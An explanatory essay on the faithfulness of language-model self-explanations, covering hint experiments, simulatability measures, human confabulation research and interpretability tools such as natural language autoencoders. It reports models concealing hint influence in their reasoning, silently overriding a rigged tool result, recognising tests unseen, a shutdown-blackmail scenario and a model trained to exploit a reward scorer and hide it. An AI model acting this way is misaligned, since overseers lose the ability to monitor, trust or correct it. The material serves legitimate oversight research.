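A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text contains a loan file, the answer "Refused" and the question "Why?", the model generates the explanation in the same way. The explanation tends to contain the reasons people usually give for refusing a loan, such as a low income, whether or not those reasons affected the answer.

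*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that asking a model to explain its answer just runs the model again. The explanation does not come from a record of the computation behind the answer, so it deserves no more trust than the answer. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said yes and added that the case appeared in legal databases.

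Sarkar's title claims more than his argument proves. He shows that an explanation cannot reflect the earlier computation if the model has no access to it. But in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token can draw on internal values that the network computed for earlier tokens. Information about the decision could therefore reach the explanation, but ordinary training does not ensure this. In one case, researchers traced how a model added two numbers and found that the model described a method it had not used.

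### Working before the answer and reasons after it

A model can write its explanation before or after its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two orders with probabilities. Let x be the loan file, y the decision and z the explanation, and let ~ mean that the program draws a text according to the model's probabilities:

- Predict, then explain: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
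- Explain, then predict: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

A rationale is an explanation that a language model writes after its decision, so it cannot have influenced that decision. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as working before its final answer, and it can influence the decision. For example, if it contains the line "monthly debts: $900 + $350 = $1,250", the model can use the total without computing it again.

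But a model might also favour "Refused" from the start and then write reasoning that leads to that answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

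Companies now sell reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Users often see only the short answer at the end, perhaps with a sentence or two of rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the decision a model explains may differ from the one it would have made if nobody had asked.

### Hints that go unmentioned

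In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a cue in a prompt, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue. In one version, the prompt began with sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then tended to choose A for the new question.

One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a cue, the model wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence was plausible. When a cue favored option A, which was "implausible", the model wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, so the sentence was implausible. Across 13 kinds of task, such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.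 Turpin's team reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it to test reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

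Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, some released as late as the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that wrong answer after a hint that added text to the question. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought relied openly on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

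A second method gave different rates. It used a search for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the cases in which the search found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
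| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why one rate is not enough. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them the judge found no acknowledgement that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an expert and then argue at length for the same answer on other grounds, so a reader would learn that the hint existed but not that it had determined the answer.

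Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen's team found. He attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The newer figures therefore do not show that reasoning models have become more faithful.

Someone who saw only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint. In a rough word count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one of OpenAI's models, GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked only for a multiple-choice answer, not for reasons.

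Mehta (2026) reports in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* that 11 models, including GPT-5.2, mentioned hints in only 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any, the models said yes in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading the original question. When Mehta told models to look for hints before answering, they reported hints in every trial that had one, but also in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these false alarms may be measurement errors, because Mehta's program counted any response containing the word "hint", which would include "I see no hints".

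The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, in its September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. OpenAI has also said that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

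In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short explanation of a large computation leaves things out, and the hint may be one of them.

Researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it because they did not mention the hint. They then replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one it did so in 60%, so the text had helped to determine those answers. Turpin's soccer question may be a similar case. The cue could have led the model to write about American football, and that sentence could then have led it to answer "implausible". The chain of thought would then include a real cause of the answer but omit the cue.

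Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden data or visual marks. They take the rise in mentions with more attempts as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

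This helps to explain the omissions but is of little use to the reader. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but someone who reads a single attempt has an 87% chance of seeing no mention of it. An explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is about as useless to a refused applicant as a false one.

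### Testing whether an explanation helps prediction

Hint tests are used to find failures, and they work only if the hint can mislead the model, which happens less often as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

The researchers turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. A model answered a question about one record and explained its answer. The researchers then picked another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Five other models each predicted how the first model would answer the question about the new record, once knowing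 only its first answer and once after also reading its explanation.

Mayne and colleagues collected 7,000 such pairs of questions and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that predictors did better without the explanation.

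Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
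| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

This share ranged from about 6% to 15% across the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues list it. One of GPT-5.2's answers shows how such an explanation can mislead. The model had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although the same principle still required going straight. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

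The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on diabetes questions but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%, so predictors would have done better without them. Even a good explanation can't make predictions perfect if the model answers the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness limits the gain to 78% for Qwen 3 32B.

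### Whether helping prediction is the same as being faithful

An explanation might help predictors just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but the advantage is small, since other models' explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain. That part of the gain could still come from faithful explanations, if models from different companies decide by similar criteria, but it does not require self-knowledge.

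Some of the gain may also come from the predictors' weaknesses. Without an explanation, they guessed too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations, which raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and Qwen 3 32B's by about 12.

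Even a perfect gain would not prove that an explanation is faithful. In the pool of applicants described earlier, everyone with sufficient income owns a car and nobody else does. If a model based its decisions only on car ownership but attributed each refusal to insufficient income, a predictor who believed the explanation would be right about everyone in the pool. The explanation would still be false, and an applicant who got a better-paid job without buying a car would be refused again. Mayne and colleagues took their test cases from real records to keep them realistic, but real records may not contain the unusual person whose case would show that such an explanation is false.

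*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a detail inserted into the input if and only if that detail changed the decision. This definition fails when two causes are each enough to produce the decision. Suppose a loan system refuses any applicant who has missed payments or insufficient income, and one applicant has both. Adding missed payments to a file that already shows insufficient income does not change the decision, and neither does changing the income from sufficient to insufficient in a file that already shows missed payments. A faithful explanation of the refusal would therefore mention neither problem.

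Researchers have no agreed way to choose between definitions of faithfulness. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and found that they did not consistently improve on others. She also notes the objection that many tests do not examine a model's internal computation, so they measure only whether its answers and explanations are consistent with each other. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so when removing words changes an answer, the meaning of those words may have little to do with it.

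Older explanation methods have sometimes done better than self-explanations when researchers have compared them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The models' self-explanations were fluent and took little computing, but their faithfulness was relatively weak. Post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable but took much more computing.

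Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results without knowing how the model produced it. This works when a person still has to make the decision. An applicant whom the model has already refused wants to know what caused the refusal, and a good argument can justify the refusal without identifying its cause.

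### People's reports of their own reasons

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that human explanations have the same structure. People cannot observe the workings of their own brains, so when asked why they did something, they too produce a new account. Psychologists have collected evidence for this since the 1970s.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. In another experiment, participants memorised word pairs meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make people name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average,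 memorising the word pairs doubled the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. Instead of citing the word pairs, participants gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or the one their mothers used.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders what would influence someone in such situations, and their guesses resembled the participants' own reports. The researchers concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common-sense theories, without direct access to its causes. Mayne's comparison of a model's own explanations with those of other models follows the same logic, but the model's own explanations had a small advantage.

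Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported choice blindness in 2005. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Psychologists use the term confabulation for false accounts like these, given without intent to deceive.

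Critics have argued that these experiments show less than they seem to. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had detected influences by comparing groups, while each participant experienced only one condition. The same objection applies to hint tests, in which researchers can compare two runs but the model cannot. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the last pair because it was no worse than the others. If so, they were right to deny that position was their reason.

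People can also report some things better than others. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, but often guess when they have to explain their behaviour afterwards. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with an interviewer who first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, though the interview may simply have helped them remember the face better.

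Human self-reports are unreliable in some conditions and quite good in others. Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud during a task from explaining one's thinking afterwards, which resembles the difference between a model's chain of thought and a rationale it gives later. But a person who thinks aloud is reporting thoughts that would have occurred anyway, while a model may need to write its chain of thought to reach the answer at all. This can make the text more closely connected to the answer than human speech is. Training can also reward a model for chains of thought that lead to good answers without checking that they mention everything that influenced the answer.

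### Whether machines face a double standard

If people confabulate, it may be unfair to reject machines for doing so. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued that many demands for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people, because judges and officials have biases they are unaware of and juries often don't have to give reasons.

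If strict rules for models led a bank to return to loan officers who were less accurate and more prejudiced, applicants would get worse decisions, and the officers' reasons might be no more faithful than the model's explanations.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One reason to agree is that a human explanation also works as a commitment. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of missed payments can expect her manager to ask why she approved someone else with the same record. She could lose her reputation and her job, so she has some incentive to act on the reasons she gives. GPT-5.2 faced no consequences when its answer to the next case contradicted the principle in its earlier explanation.

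People have long experience of each other's evasions and mistakes, which helps them judge when to doubt a human explanation. They have much less experience of language models, which write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she handles, but one model may decide loans for every branch of a bank, so a false account of its reasons can mislead far more people.

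A higher standard is also easier to apply to a model than to a person. Researchers could test GPT-5.2 simply by swapping the men and women in the question and running it again, but a juror cannot forget a trial and hear it again with the defendant's sex changed.

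## Putting a network's internal states into words

A language model's account of why it refused a loan may be only a plausible guess, but anyone who has the model's parameters can record the numbers it computed while producing the refusal. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. A language model has one activation for each token at each layer, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. Some researchers split an activation into parts and label them, while others train a second language model to describe it.

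### Splitting an activation into features

Under superposition, the numbers in an activation do not correspond to concepts one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to undo this. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. Training minimises

‖h − Σ sᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |sᵢ|

where h is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, sᵢ is that feature's strength and λ is the price of using features. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt copy. The second makes it cheaper to use a few weak features than many strong ones.

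The earlier example of five concepts on two neurons shows how this can go wrong. Dog was at (1, 0) and heart at (−0.81, 0.59), so an input with both gives the activation (0.19, 0.59). A sparse autoencoder can rebuild this from dog and heart, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But apple, at (0.31, 0.95), gives the same activation at a strength of 0.62, for a penalty of 0.62λ. Training therefore favours apple, which is not in the input. Such coincidences should be much rarer with thousands of numbers instead of two, but training still rewards accurate, low-penalty reconstruction whether or not the concepts are correct.

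Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not reward features that people can understand. A person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. The OpenAI project that labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL automated this step and tested the labels by having a model predict from each label how active the neuron would be on other text.

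A label can pass that test by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause. If a feature responds to Texas, and most of the Texan texts in the sample are about oil, the label "oil" will predict the feature's activity quite well. The error will show up only if someone tests the label on a text about oil somewhere else, such as Norway.

### Tracing features to an answer

A label describes when a feature is active, but not what the network does with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These diagrams link the active features to each other and to the output, with an estimate of how much each one contributed.

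In one case, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, and then to the answer, "Austin". They tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas features and inserting features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing the Texas features would have made no difference if they had played no role in the answer.

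In another case, the model had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. An estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 together leave only 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

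That description matches the method taught in school, but the graph showed no sign that the model had carried a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and separately developed its own way of adding during training. Psychologists have found a similar mismatch in people's reports of their own reasons, but here researchers could inspect the computation.

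A serious limitation of attribution graphs is that researchers draw them for a substitute model, which they train to imitate the original using parts that are easier to read. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying mice to learn about humans. If the substitute computes the same outputs differently, the graph may describe steps that the original never takes. Interventions reduce this risk because researchers change features found with the substitute but observe the original model's answer, as they did when it answered "Sacramento".

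The graphs also take a lot of work, because people have to group the features and interpret the links for every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Asking another model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples, each pairing a set of activations with the desired output. A researcher can then give the oracle an activation and ask, for instance, what language a text is in.

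Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles therefore had to get the word from the activations, and they named it correctly in 17% to 65% of cases, depending on the oracle. This is good evidence that activations contain readable information that a model does not write, but an auditor also needs to know which answers to trust.

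Asking the oracle for its confidence did not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. One oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it named a wrong word. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. The correct answer appeared in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each of them.

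Oracles have two other weaknesses. Developers can train them only on questions whose answers they already know, and a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the suggestion is plausible.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both the question and the need for known answers. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses three copies of a language model:

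1. The target model, whose parameters stay fixed, processes some text. The program records one of its activations, h, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, gets a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The program inserts h into the prompt in place of the numbers for one token. The verbaliser then writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
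3. The third copy, the reconstructor, gets z but not h. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, and computes a reconstruction, AR(z).
4. The training program compares AR(z) with h and adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring them closer together.

The quantity to minimise is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, from the slope of the error. The verbaliser cannot learn like this because it draws its words at random, and the error has no slope with respect to a word. It learns by reinforcement instead. For one activation, it might write three descriptions that lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training then makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

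Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction. The three autoencoders they evaluated, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

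### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require z to be good English, or even to relate to h. A string of nonsense would work if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE continued to rise.

The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what would be most important to a language model for predicting the next words. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. It also taught the verbaliser to imitate another model's guesses about what the target model was representing, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

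During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from its warm-start style. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t)/Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability that the verbaliser now gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability it gave after the warm start. If it gave a nonsense token a probability of one in a million then and gives it one half now, the divergence for that choice of token is about 9 bits. The nonsense has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh that penalty.

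These measures seem to have worked. Rewording the descriptions, changing the order of their passages or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. The writing still got worse as training went on.

The method requires a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

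### From rabbit to mouse

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rhyme with a line ending in "rabbit". A description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before it wrote the second line.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations. Let Δ be the edited reconstruction minus the original one. The researchers added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled by a chosen strength α:

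h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the description was connected to something that affected the rhyme. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding Δ might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not name any number to output. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then replaced the reward for even numbers in the descriptions with a penalty. Adding the resulting difference at a single token made odd answers more common.

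Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added numbers act like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

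### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written only in English. Descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

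The researchers found the same pattern in four other transcripts, where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions kept naming the language of the coming reply and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

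This is their most convincing case because the final evidence did not depend on the autoencoder. The researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, but the faulty examples would still have been faulty if the descriptions had been wrong.

The researchers used attribution graphs to check another case. They had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graphs confirmed this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

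### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, one description at the line break in the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the prompt. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, acknowledges that descriptions of the model's reasoning could contain similar errors, which are much harder to catch.

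To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had another model judge each checkable claim in the resulting descriptions. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to any single detail.

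They also deleted claims one at a time to see how the reconstruction changed. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, though the results for individual texts were too noisy to identify the false claims reliably. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although one would expect training to remove them if they are less useful for reconstruction.

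### Suspicions of being tested

Anthropic uses the method mainly to look for things that a model represents but does not write. In safety tests, researchers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and in one transcript its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a test. But the description of an activation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

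According to Anthropic, descriptions of the model's internal states showed signs that it was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness, so sampling 100 would probably have given higher figures.

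No one can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, and it rose or fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound more natural. Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that responds to stiff, artificial wording would produce the same results, whether or not it amounts to a belief about being tested.

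In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover this motive. Auditors with the autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, but auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

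### Finding a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes the state's role, and a good reconstruction supports only the first.

In the loan formula example, suppose a network's activation for the refused applicant consists only of the values of A, B and C, which are (0, 0, 1). A verbaliser writes, "Insufficient income, missed payments and more than two years at one address; the address is the reason for the refusal." The reconstructor can recover (0, 0, 1) exactly from the part before the semicolon. The part after it is false but doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the description still gets a perfect score.

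An intervention would expose the error. Changing C to 0 lowers the score from 0.1 to 0, and the bank still refuses the loan. Changing A and B to 1 raises the score to 0.9, and the bank approves it. The claim about the address led to a wrong prediction, but the reconstruction score does not measure whether predictions are correct.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words mattered, since the edits to the rhyme and the reward changed what the model did. But they say the words mattered because they pointed to a different activation. The researchers learned what that activation did by watching the model's output, not from the score.

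The paper also draws on the deletion experiment, arguing that if the score measured truth, deleting a false claim should have the same effect whether or not the claim was close to the subject. This argument is weaker, because a false claim can be partly true. Naming the wrong source on Korean history still conveys that the text is about Korean history, so an accurate measure could reasonably give it some credit.

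Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that reconstruction guarantees truth, and they recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld's reply is that other means are often unavailable where people most want to use the method, such as for a deployed model suspected of hiding a goal. They propose three conditions for treating a description as evidence:

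- Someone has to test at least a sample of the claims about what states do by changing the states and observing the model.
- Reports should keep the identifying part of a description separate from claims about a state's role.
- The amount of checking should increase with the cost of a mistake, and reports should give the rate of false claims among those that people can check.

The reconstructor makes the first condition easier to meet. A researcher can edit one claim, compute the difference between the reconstructions before and after the edit, and add that difference to the activation, as with the rabbit and the mouse. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score isn't evidence for that claim.

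### Can the score detect one false claim?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft from October, tests a similar idea experimentally with an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor converted different descriptions into activations, and the test measured how often the activation from the original description was closer to the real activation than the one from a rival description.

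The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed, where guessing would give 50%. The second result covers 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. The descriptions were therefore very good for identifying a conversation but barely useful for telling a true account of it from a slightly false one.

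The reconstructor was much more sensitive to a description's wording than to its accuracy. Replacing a true detail with a similar false one, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance, moved the reconstructed activation an average of only 0.06 degrees further from the real one. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further away.

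The geometry helps explain this. The reconstruction typically missed the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that gap. Such a small sideways move barely changes the distance to the real activation, just as someone 22 miles north of a town hardly gets further from it by walking 1.6 miles east.

The experiment assumes that every original description is true, which is doubtful because verbalisers often invent details. If a claim was already false before the rival description changed it, the experiment compared two false claims, and a result near 50% would not be surprising. The test also covered only claims that a person could check by reading the conversation, so it is unknown whether the method does better or worse with claims about a model's plans.

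*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) examined individual claims in the descriptions, also with an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction of the activations got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The descriptions as a whole still reconstructed the activations well, even when reworded, but not when their main content words were removed. The reconstruction score therefore depended mostly on the gist of the text.

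The 2% is a lower bound, because the audit is not very sensitive. When tested on a topic that the activation did encode, the audit detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be roughly 7%. Some of the details may also have been missing from the activation, in which case no verbaliser could have read them there.

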